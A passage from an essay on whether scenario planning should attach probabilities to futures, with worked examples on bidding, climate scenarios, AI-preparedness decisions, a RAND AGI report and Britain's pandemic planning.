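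Planners will meet both kinds of case. Suppose a planner gives a 50% chance to AI progress stalling and 50% to an American company building the most capable systems, then realises that a Chinese company might build them instead. If her estimate of a stall didn't depend on who was in the lead, this case is like the coin, and she should take the Chinese company's probability entirely from the American company's 50%. If she also learns that more companies are trying than she had thought, a stall becomes less likely too.

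Discoveries can also remove old possibilities, and a later version of the theory by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allows for this. In the experiments in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues, 2025), people didn't systematically depart from the proportional rule when the changed world kept elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually discarded their old model. Doing so may well be sensible, but it means the rule is least useful after the largest surprises. The rule also applies only after somebody has found the missing possibility.

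### The price of covering everything

Planners can avoid gaps by making their scenarios very broad. For example, "AI progress speeds up, slows down or stays the same" is a complete list, but it is useless as a prediction because it rules nothing out.

A coarse estimate is more likely to be accurate than a precise one, but less informative. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied this trade-off by asking participants in three studies to rank estimates of quantities in order of preference. An essay that Mandelkern co-wrote illustrates the choice with a question about who would win the Republican nomination. "Trump or DeSantis" was more likely to be right than "Trump", but it gave the listener less information. In a follow-up paper, Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that researchers should judge estimates partly by how well they serve the people who receive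 them, not only by how often they contain the truth.

A complete list can still be useful if its boundaries are in the right places. The charging company in the earlier example fails if the number of electric cars grows by less than about 26% a year. A list with two entries, growth below 26% and growth of 26% or more, covers every possibility, and the company's managers would want to act differently in each case. They learn this from the calculation that produced the threshold, since the list itself is no more a prediction than the one about AI progress. Steele and Stefánsson similarly write in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the best we can do is try to account for the ways the world might be in at least as much detail as our purposes require. How detailed the list should be therefore depends on the decision, and a list that suits the charging company may not help a carmaker.

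Many scenario planners would say that they never wanted a complete list. Wack wanted to change how managers pictured the world, and a few scenarios that contradict that picture in different ways might be enough. A manager who has worked out how to survive a fall in demand may respond faster to a quite different shock, because she no longer takes growth for granted. Shell's "three miracles" scenario served this purpose, although it added almost nothing to the company's coverage of likely futures. A set of 200 carefully bounded regions would cover far more but probably change fewer minds, because nobody would remember it.

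This is a strong defence, but it gives up the claim that a scenario set protects an organisation by including whatever happens. Planners who rely on it can't also cite a scenario that happened to match events as proof that the method works. They are claiming instead that managers who have worked through a varied set of scenarios cope better with events outside it than managers who haven't. Reading the scenarios can't settle whether that claim is true. The fault-tree results give some reason to doubt it, because the students concentrated on the branches they were shown even after the instructions warned them that the tree was probably incomplete.

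## What does a probability say that a list of possibilities does not?

Suppose three companies are bidding to build a bridge, and a steel supplier asks two forecasters who will win. The first says any of them could. The second gives the companies chances of 70%, 20% and 10%. Both answers cover every outcome in which one of the three gets the contract. But the first forecaster commits to nothing more, so the supplier can't score him.

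She could read his answer as a third each, though he never said so. Whoever wins, he is then off by two-thirds for the winner and one-third for each loser, and his Brier score is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67. The second forecaster's score depends on the winner:

| Winner | Equal thirds | 70%, 20%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Second company | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Third company | 0.67 | 1.34 |

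If her probabilities are right, she will average 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 1.14 + 0.1 × 1.34 = 0.46 over many such contracts. If the companies are evenly matched, she will average 0.87, which is worse than the 0.67 she would get by giving each company a third. But she can be quite overconfident and still do better than equal thirds, as long as the favourite wins slightly more than half the time and the other two split the remaining wins two to one, as she forecast.

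Her answer is also more useful because a supplier with time to court only one customer now knows which to call, whereas "possible" meant only that none of the chances was zero.

### Counting scenarios

When a set of scenarios comes without probabilities, counting them doesn't show how likely an outcome is, because the count depends on how the writers divided up the possibilities. One of the five scenarios that GO-Science published in 2025 describes AI that disappoints, which might suggest a one-in-five chance of disappointment. If GO-Science had split that scenario into three, with progress stalling because of an electricity shortage, a run of lawsuits or a technical dead end, three of the seven scenarios, or 43%, would end in disappointment. If it had instead merged the other four into one, the share would be one in two.

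Counting possibilities gives their probabilities when there is reason to think they are equally likely. A fair die has six identically shaped faces and no heavier side, so each face has a one-in-six chance. Scenario writers have no such reason, because they choose how many scenarios to write.

The same problem affects an argument in online debates about advanced AI. One person describes how AI could destroy humanity, and a sceptic finds a flaw in the story. The sceptic describes a good future, and someone finds a flaw in that too. Because refuting one story does little to refute the others, some people propose asking how many of all the possible scenarios end well and how many end badly. But there is no fixed number of scenarios to count. A pessimist can list a dozen ways of losing control of an AI system and a single treaty that would prevent them all, while an optimist can treat loss of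 control as one scenario and list a dozen treaties.

It makes more sense to ask how likely the good endings are in total. Someone might argue, for instance, that a good future needs five things to go right. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Critics can then dispute any of the five figures, or whether all five things are necessary. They can also point out that a disaster may also need five steps.

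The probabilities people give often depend partly on how many possibilities are listed. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the events the questioner lists, a bias called partition dependence. They suggest that people start with the equal split and then adjust too little for what they know. Suppose an analyst would give a recession a 10% chance on careful reflection, but she moves only two-thirds of the way from the equal split to that figure. If the form lists two outcomes, she starts at 50% and ends at about 23%. If it lists five, she starts at 20% and ends at about 13%.

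Partition dependence appeared both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox and Clemen also linked it to the fault-tree experiments. Earlier researchers had explained those results by proposing that people overlook causes they can't see, find the categories ambiguous or take the diagram as a hint, but Fox and Clemen argued that these explanations don't fully account for the bias.

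*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four related experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans recruited online. About half estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, a wording that suggests two outcomes. The rest estimated the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both wordings describe the same event, but the median estimates were 24% and 15%. In another question, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of a job offer. The median was 70% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 50% when it suggested ten.

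One question tested whether the wording that suggested seven outcomes simply makes people give lower numbers. It used an event that covered five of the seven days, so an equal split among days would give it 71%. That wording raised the median from 60% to 71%.

Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003. A question about a group of thirty possible outcomes showed no reliable difference. The wording also made no clear difference to how many people chose an uncertain larger payment over a smaller guaranteed one (21% and 24%), so the evidence that wording affects the numbers people give is stronger than the evidence that it affects what they do.

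People also seem to count possibilities when they receive new information. Fox and Levav report in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, cross out those that the information excludes and count the rest. Someone who reads GO-Science's scenarios and later rules out the one in which AI disappoints might therefore give each of the other four a 25% chance, even if events so far fit one of them much better. None of these experiments used scenario sets, but a planner who publishes four bad futures and one good one has some reason to expect readers to think the good one unlikely.

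### Why many planners refuse to give numbers

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but she knows from experience roughly what share will, so she can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called this risk. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any others that nobody has a record of similar cases. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, questions the widespread use of probability to think about the future, arguing that observed frequencies are a poor basis for it.

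A probability can also express how strongly someone believes something, even without a long record of similar events. Mellers and colleagues asked volunteers whether Berlusconi would leave office by 1 January 2012. That could happen only once, but they could still score the volunteers by combining their forecasts on that question with their forecasts on many others. Scoring forecasts about the distant future is harder, because it may take decades to collect enough results to tell whether a forecaster is any good.

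The British economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed replacing probability with potential surprise. A person rates how surprised she would be if something happened, from not at all to as surprised as she would be by something she thought impossible. Unlike probabilities, these degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total. The steel supplier might not be surprised if any of the three bidders won, and if she hears of a fourth, she doesn't have to change her view of the others. She can also split one outcome into several without making it seem more likely. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, argues that Shackle's theory supports scenario planners' preference for plausibility over probability and their interest in extreme outcomes.

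Shackle's approach deals well with possibilities nobody has thought of yet, but it helps less in comparing the ones already on the list. If no winner would surprise the supplier, she has only the first forecaster's answer. If a win for the third company would mildly surprise her, she has a ranking but can't tell whether the company's chance of winning is one in ten or one in fifty.

Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s partly because probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. A forecaster can meet this objection by adding "none of the above" and assigning it a probability, although the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment gave their catch-all category too low a probability.

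Millett lists several practical objections to assigning probabilities to scenarios. Numbers look more precise than they are, and they distract managers from the story. Teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how likely they are. The least likely scenario may also be the most dangerous. A colleague of Wack's remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

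Some planners tell managers to treat all the scenarios as equally likely, so that they prepare for each one. But if four scenarios are equally likely and cover every possible outcome, each has a 25% chance. The planners have made a probability forecast, and its probabilities depend on how many scenarios they wrote.

Planners who avoid probabilities usually ask for plausible scenarios instead. Explaining each step of a story can make it more plausible, but every extra step makes the whole story less likely to come true. But Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, warns that if participants take "plausible" to mean much the same as "probable", asking for plausible scenarios won't stretch their thinking. It is hard to see how GO-Science's team could have eliminated particularly implausible combinations without some idea of how likely they were.

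Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, looked at the history of both terms and concluded that planners shouldn't have to choose between them. They thought the choice had needlessly divided the field into schools, and tentatively suggested that planners could combine the two ideas in more ways.

### What planners lose without them

In Millett's experience, managers rarely take every scenario equally seriously, even when planners ask them to. Both the writers and the executives favour the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to match the company's culture and hopes. He argues that probabilities make them examine likely futures that they would otherwise dismiss as unattractive. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, leaders who thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic threw out all three scenarios. If someone had asked them for a probability,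 they would at least have had to say how unrealistic they thought it was, and a colleague could have asked why.

Probabilities also reveal disagreements. Two directors may both call a scenario plausible when one means a 5% chance and the other means 60%. The directors can also revise their figures as news arrives, which is hard to do with a bare list unless the news rules something out. Managers can compare the future they want with the one they expect, and if the one they want has only a 15% chance, they can look for ways to make it more likely.

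At the research institute Battelle, Millett and his colleagues used a cross-impact method with up to 24 factors. Software adjusted the experts' starting probabilities and ranked the resulting scenarios by how often they came up. Unlike a count of published stories, this ranking depended on judgements of likelihood, though it could be no more reliable than those judgements.

Besides time, Millett's conditions for using probabilities include enough money, a team that understands probabilities, and managers who value numbers and know their limits. A company could meet all of these organisational conditions and still know too little about its subject to give good probabilities. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, start from the subject instead and examine scenario planning as an aid where prediction is difficult.

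People also tend to be overconfident when they give probabilities. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) summarises laboratory studies in which people estimated ranges for quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The ranges should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, but they missed it 5% to 50% of the time, depending on the study.

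The Center at Carnegie Mellon University wanted forecasters to express more of their uncertainty. It drew on a 2008 paper by Granger Morgan and David Keith, who argued that detailed storylines without probabilities are likely to make overconfidence worse, because a vivid account of one route to an outcome makes other routes harder to imagine. They recommended building scenarios that cover whole regions of possible outcomes, which can be given probabilities. Researchers can also measure overconfidence in a set of ranges, but not in a list of stories.

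### The quarrel over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued about this for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. Its experts produced them with six computer models and gave none of them a probability. A footnote in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* calls them all "equally sound", which a hasty reader could take to mean equally likely.

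The IPCC's next assessment, in 2001, projected warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. A government would want to know whether the top of that range had a chance of one in five or one in a thousand. The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that if the experts didn't estimate likelihoods, the people using the scenarios would have to do it themselves. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), which argued that scientists should research every potential outcome and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

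Emissions are especially hard to predict because people react to predictions. If scientists announce a 60% chance of very high emissions, governments may cut them and make the forecast wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, thought this problem was largely intractable. They saw more promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, such as the chance of 3°C of warming if emissions follow a particular path. Scientists can estimate this kind of probability without predicting what governments will do.

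Some IPCC contributors still wanted the next assessment to include probabilities that represented a scientific consensus. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) thought this reasonable for some physical quantities, such as climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), where researchers can compare models with temperature records going back to 1856. They found such methods less convincing for the social and economic forces behind emissions, because the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. They noted that some researchers had estimated the probability of future emissions from how often a result appeared across models, which is close to counting scenarios.

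They also disagreed with people who hoped that expert probabilities would replace politically motivated guesses. They argued that decision makers are most likely to believe the experts whose probabilities fit their own values and priorities. A consensus figure might also lead decision makers to prepare for too narrow a range of futures.

The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making later remarked that, as far as it knew, the developers had never used the one strictly correct argument against assigning probabilities to their scenarios. Each scenario was an exact path through a continuous range of possibilities, and any exact path has zero probability. That argument does not apply to the probability that emissions in 2100 will fall between two stated levels.

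The 40 scenarios also covered a narrower range than their number might suggest. In December 2006, NASA Earth Observatory reported on probabilistic projections of carbon dioxide emissions by Keller, Miltich and colleagues that extended far beyond the range of previously published scenarios. The wider range also came from a model and may have been wrong, but it shows that even a large set of scenarios can leave out futures that other researchers take seriously.

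Later events support Schneider's worry that users would supply their own likelihoods. Around 2011, climate modellers adopted four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for an extra heating effect of 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. It assumed a huge increase in coal use and no policies to limit emissions. Many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", so readers could easily think it was the likely result if governments did nothing new.

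In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that RCP8.5 had been intended as an unlikely, high-risk case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, partly because it closely matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005. In 2021 the IPCC again attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but noted that recent developments in energy had led researchers to consider the highest emissions unlikely.

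The scenarios that modellers have designed for the IPCC's next assessment have a lower maximum for emissions than the previous set. The old maximum is harder to defend now that renewable energy is cheaper and more countries have climate policies. The new scenarios still have no probabilities attached, although the modellers considered likelihood when deciding which futures to include.

Probabilities might not have worked better, since experts in 2001 or 2011 might have failed to foresee how cheap solar power would become and given heavy coal use too high a chance. But if they had given RCP8.5's range of emissions a 20% chance, readers would have been less likely to mistake it for the expected course, and later researchers could have lowered the figure openly.

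### Between a list and a number

A forecaster who distrusts exact probabilities can give ranges, which researchers call imprecise probabilities. She might give the first bidder for the bridge a chance of between 50% and 80%, the second between 10% and 30%, and the third between 5% and 20%. Saying only that a company could win gives the widest range, anything above zero, and the supplier learns more as the range narrows. If the three companies are the only possible winners, the lower limits must add up to no more than 100% and the upper limits to at least 100%.

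Someone who knows nothing about the bidders could avoid partition dependence by answering "between 0% and 100%" for each of them, however many there were. People don't seem to do this. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on how the possibilities were divided.

Experts may find it easier to agree on a ranking than on probabilities. In an example from Lempert and colleagues, 2.5°C is a more likely value for climate sensitivity than 4.5°C. But a ranking leaves out the size of the differences, so a forecaster who thinks the three bidders' chances are 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% would give the same ranking as one who thinks they are 35%, 33% and 32%. A ranking also depends on how the writer divides the scenarios. If three scenarios have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the writer splits the first into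 two equally likely versions, the 35% scenario becomes the most likely.

For many decisions, people only need to know whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a flood barrier costs £1 million and would prevent £8 million of damage if there were a flood during its lifetime. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of a flood is above 12.5%. An engineer who estimates 20% and another who estimates 60% disagree widely, but both put the risk above the threshold.

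Lempert and colleagues describe a similar use of probabilities in climate policy. An analyst might find that one policy is better than another whenever climate sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it. Officials then only have to agree on which side is more likely. The researchers also describe an analysis of how probable large climate impacts and large swings in climate would have to be before a government should abandon a particular strategy for cutting emissions. This approach works if the experts' estimates all fall on the same side of the threshold. If their estimates of the flood risk range from 5% to 20%, the town needs better evidence or some other way to decide whether to build the barrier.

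## Can a plan be chosen without probabilities?

A council whose engineers put the chance of a flood anywhere from 5% to 20% still has to decide whether to build a flood barrier. Some decision rules need no probabilities, only an estimate of how each plan would turn out in each scenario.

Suppose a government is deciding how much to prepare for advanced AI, and it considers scenarios of slow, steady and fast progress. The table shows its losses in billions of pounds, including the cost of preparing and the damage that preparation doesn't prevent. The figures in brackets are regrets, which are how much more each plan loses than the best plan for that scenario.

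| Plan | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 4 (2) | 10 (9) | 9 |
| Prepare moderately | 3 (3) | 2 (0) | 6 (5) | 5 |
| Prepare heavily | 7 (7) | 5 (3) | 1 (0) | 7 |

If progress is fast, waiting loses 10 and heavy preparation loses 1, so the regret for waiting is 9. The minimax regret rule picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which here is moderate preparation.

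A more pessimistic government might compare the worst losses instead. These are 10, 6 and 7, so it would also prepare moderately. But suppose fast progress causes further damage that no plan can prevent, adding 20 to the loss under each plan. The worst losses are now 30, 26 and 21, so the government would switch to heavy preparation because of this unavoidable damage. The regrets stay the same, because they measure only the losses that a different plan could have avoided.

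The government could also look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably in many scenarios. If the government can bear a loss of 6, moderate preparation is the only plan that is acceptable in all three scenarios. If it can bear only 5, every plan fails in exactly one scenario, so the rule gives no reason to choose one plan over another.

### Where the probability went

If the government drops fast progress from its list, the maximum regrets become 2 for waiting, 3 for moderate preparation and 7 for heavy preparation, so waiting has the smallest. Officials who left out fast progress because it seemed far-fetched would have treated its probability as zero, perhaps without discussing a number. Adding a scenario can also change the choice, as raising its probability could. If very fast progress would bring losses of 20 after waiting, 14 after moderate preparation and 3 after heavy preparation,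 adding it would give heavy preparation the smallest maximum regret.

Minimax regret does avoid one problem with counting scenarios, because splitting fast progress into five nearly identical versions leaves the maximum regrets almost unchanged.

The choice also depends on which other plans are available. Suppose parliament rules out waiting. Moderate preparation is now the best remaining plan for slow progress, so the regret for heavy preparation in that scenario falls from 7 to 4. The maximum regret for moderate preparation is still 5, so heavy preparation now has the lowest maximum regret and is chosen. The choice changed even though the losses stayed the same and waiting would not have been chosen anyway. Many decision theorists consider this a serious flaw in the rule.

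Probabilities avoid both problems, and the government may not need precise ones. Let p be the probability of fast progress, and suppose slow and steady progress share the rest equally. The average losses are then:

- waiting: 2 + 8p
- moderate preparation: 2.5 + 3.5p
- heavy preparation: 6 − 5p

Moderate preparation is the best plan when the chance of fast progress is between about 11% and 41%. Waiting is better below that range, and heavy preparation is better above it. Advisers who put the chance at 15% and 35% can therefore agree on moderate preparation, but if one says 5% and the other 15%, the first will favour waiting and the second moderate preparation.

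The lower threshold depends heavily on how the remaining probability is split between slow and steady progress. If the government rules out steady progress, moderate preparation doesn't beat waiting until p reaches about 43%. If it rules out slow progress, moderate preparation always beats waiting. The upper threshold stays between about 38% and 44% in all these cases. So the advisers could settle the case for heavy preparation by discussing only fast progress, but to choose between waiting and moderate preparation they would also have to discuss how likely slow progress is.

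### Searching for futures in which a plan fails

Real decisions involve far more than three scenarios. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, argued that any small set of scenarios for a complex future is "ultimately arbitrary" and that scenario planning offers no systematic way to compare policies. Their alternative, robust decision making, uses a computer to look for futures in which a plan would fail.

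Analysts start by listing the actions available, the uncertainties outside the decision makers' control, how these might combine to produce results, and the measures different people would use to judge those results. They put all this into a computer model and run it hundreds to millions of times, each time pairing one plan with one set of assumptions about the world. The analysts then propose a plan that seems to do well compared with the alternatives, and the computer searches for runs in which it does badly. They use those failures to redesign the plan and search again. When they can't improve it much further, they describe the futures in which it still fails, so that decision makers can choose whether to accept the risk.

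Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. A group of RAND experts stood in for people with different interests, and the team judged results by four sets of values. It tested fixed policies, from continuing as before to a crash effort, and none was robust. The team had more success with policies that set an environmental target ten years ahead and adjusted every year to reach it. The policy it chose also relaxed the effort if costs rose too high. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call this kind of cost limit a "safety valve" and suggest it for cutting greenhouse-gas emissions.

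The method is useful when people disagree about the future, because they can test a plan together without first agreeing on a forecast. Someone who distrusts the plan can propose a future in which it would fail, and the analysts can add that future to the model. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) later applied the method to choosing a mix of munitions.

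But a million runs can all share the same omission. Lempert and colleagues hoped a large enough collection would include something close to whatever happened, and they asked their stand-in stakeholders to invent surprises to add to the model. This helps only with surprises somebody in the group can imagine. The ranges analysts choose for each uncertainty matter for the same reason that dropping fast progress mattered in the government's table. Lempert and colleagues describe decision makers as making a wager when they choose not to protect themselves against the few futures in which the plan still fails. That wager is hard to judge without some idea of the odds, though by then the decision makers need to consider the odds of only those few futures.

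### Leaving the date open

A planner can also put off part of the decision. A contingency plan does this for a single event, and it is often cheap because most of the money is spent only if the event happens. In James Dewar's assumption-based planning, which Lempert and colleagues describe, planners look for weaknesses in an existing plan. They then add actions to influence which future comes about, hedges in case a bad one does, and signposts, which are observable events that show the plan should change.

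Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues extended this idea in 2013 to whole sequences of actions, in a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners state what they want to achieve. For each possible action, they work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet those goals, and use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. They then draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with transfer stations where they could switch from one action to another. They choose a first action that keeps good routes open, and decide what to measure so they know when to switch.

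For example, suppose a sea wall will protect a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and then the town will need a tidal barrier. The wall will last 100 years if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and 50 years if it rises 10. The council can build the wall now without knowing how fast the sea will rise, provided it keeps land free for the barrier.

The council does need to know when to start building the barrier, which takes 15 years. At 10 millimetres a year, the sea rises 15 centimetres during construction, so work must begin once it has risen 35 centimetres. If the rise might speed up to 20 millimetres a year, work must begin at 20 centimetres. The council has replaced a forecast for the whole century with a judgement about how fast the sea could rise over 15 years. That judgement is much easier to make, but someone still has to decide which speeds are too unlikely to plan for.

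The government in the AI example could use a similar plan. Suppose it monitors progress, which adds 1 to its loss in every scenario, and starts preparing only when the signposts appear. If its total losses in the three scenarios are 1, 3 and 5, the plan's maximum regret is 4, which is lower than for moderate preparation. But the plan works only if the government can respond faster than the situation changes. If fast progress leaves no time to act on the warning, the government loses 11 in that scenario, 10 from waiting and 1 from monitoring, and the plan's maximum regret is 10.

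### RAND's advice on AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026), applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

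Sarma and colleagues take seriously the shift towards earlier AGI dates in surveys, prediction markets and models. But they have little confidence in any particular date, because AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check whether its forecasters are well calibrated. They advise governments to use the forecasts to build scenarios rather than to choose the best plan for one predicted date. In the earlier example, a government that thought slow progress most likely and planned only for that would wait, then lose 10 if progress was fast.

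Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with defence planning. Military planners may disagree about the chance of a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11, but they prepare responses without first agreeing on a probability. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to plan in the same way for AGI scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those for which nobody has prepared.

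They also recommend clear triggers for reconsidering a plan. If AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, planners should revise assumptions that depend on AGI being far off. The right trigger depends on the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities even if the model isn't on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait until there are measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments would have to build retraining and unemployment insurance systems beforehand because these take years to set up. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are.

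Sarma and colleagues warn against making any of these triggers an automatic "trip wire". AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. This is reasonable, but the same history could also be a reason to make triggers automatic. If governments tend to let milestones pass, a trigger that leads only to another discussion may achieve very little.

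The trigger for automated AI research also has a practical problem. AI companies are in the best position to measure how much of their research AI does, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that competition may make the companies reluctant to share the figure. If only the companies have it, a government can't use it to decide when to respond.

### What the money has to come from

Preparing for one scenario takes money and staff from another. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems. They add that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors or discourage research without anyone knowing it was abandoned, and that appeals to catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precautions.

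They favour investments that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international cooperation. Others have looked for similar measures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting, attended by two members of Congress, on "no-regrets" actions the United States could take on AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled military threats. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

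Taken literally, a no-regrets plan would be the best available plan in every scenario, and no plan in the government's table comes close. People usually use the phrase for measures that are cheap and widely useful, but there are probably more of these than any budget can cover. Suppose a department has money either to hire AI evaluators, who would prevent £100 million of damage if progress is fast, or to expand retraining, which would prevent £40 million of damage if it isn't. The evaluators are the better choice if the chance of fast progress is above about 29%. Anyone who chooses between them on these figures is assuming that the chance is above or below that threshold, even if they never discuss it.

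Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is worse than preparing too early. This argument also depends on how likely fast progress is. In the government's table, moderate preparation is worse than heavy preparation by 5 if progress is fast, and heavy is worse than moderate by 3 or 4 if it isn't. Being caught unprepared is therefore worse, but heavy preparation is still the better choice only if the chance of fast progress is above about 41%. If being unprepared were worse by 50 instead of 5, the threshold would drop to about 7%. The argument is strong for inexpensive security measures against very large dangers, but much weaker as a general reason to plan for early AGI.

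Defence planners face this problem too, since they can't buy the best equipment for every conceivable war. They can prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability because they have already judged it likely enough to deserve a share of the budget. Sarma and colleagues make a similar rough judgement of likelihood when they restrict planning to "plausible" scenarios. Their advice is a good way to stop arguments over exact dates from delaying all preparation, but it doesn't settle how much a finance ministry should spend.

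### The pandemic Britain planned for

Britain's preparations for a pandemic went wrong in several of these ways. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, describes how officials grouped similar risks together and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group. They meant these as scenarios, not predictions, but a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had already warned that people might confuse the two. Officials also left out risks they considered too unlikely. In 2019 the cut-off was a 1-in-100,000 chance over the next one to two years.

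They had only two scenarios for infectious disease in people. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and make 32.8 million ill, while a new infection other than influenza would kill 200 and make 2,000 ill. The health department had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in many countries in 2002 and 2003 but never became a pandemic. The department's expert committee had called a new infection likely but declined to give any further estimate of its likelihood or impact.

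No scenario described a new disease, other than influenza, that spread through the whole population. By June 2023, Covid-19 had been involved in more than 225,000 deaths in the UK. That number isn't directly comparable with the 820,000 deaths in the influenza scenario, which assumed no countermeasures, but it is more than a thousand times the number in the other scenario.

The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had updated it. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those would die if there was no effective treatment. For the 2020 population of 67 million, that is 67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths. It also assumed that the government would almost certainly be unable to contain the virus, so it dealt mainly with how to cope with the sick and the dead. Officials believed they could adapt the strategy to other respiratory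 diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

When Covid-19 arrived, UK ministers effectively abandoned their pandemic plan. The country had no system for large-scale testing, tracing and isolation, and England's specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases routinely had eight beds between them. Nobody had planned a national lockdown, so the government devised one during the emergency. South Korea and Taiwan, which had learned from outbreaks of MERS and SARS, could quickly expand testing and isolate people.

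Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that the assumption about containment was a much bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He had inherited the strategy in July 2018 and been responsible for it since, so he had an interest in blaming it, but the evidence mostly supports him. If officials had added a coronavirus scenario and kept the assumption, they would have prepared to cope with those deaths as well. In 2016 they tested the influenza plans in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation that began in the seventh week of a pandemic, so nobody taking part could practise stopping the first cases from spreading. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, only partly agreed with Hancock, because he thought the country also needed a plan in case everything else failed.

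Hallett recommended considering a wider range of scenarios and giving less weight to how likely each one is. Katharine Hammond, who had run the government's emergency planning unit, had told the inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have taken more work than her unit had the capacity for. Whitty and the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance said in their evidence that they wanted the country to develop general capabilities it could combine in different ways, instead of a detailed plan for every disease. This approach might reduce the planning work. Laboratories and contact tracers would be useful against many infections, including some that nobody had put in a scenario.

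This supports making a robust plan, but it gives less support for ignoring likelihood. Coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks of dangerous disease since 2002 that stopped short of a pandemic, and an expert witness told the inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Officials who had thought harder about likelihood would have had a strong reason to include one in their planning. Hallett also accepted that preparation has proper limits and that a false alarm can do disproportionate harm, which makes it difficult to set likelihood aside.

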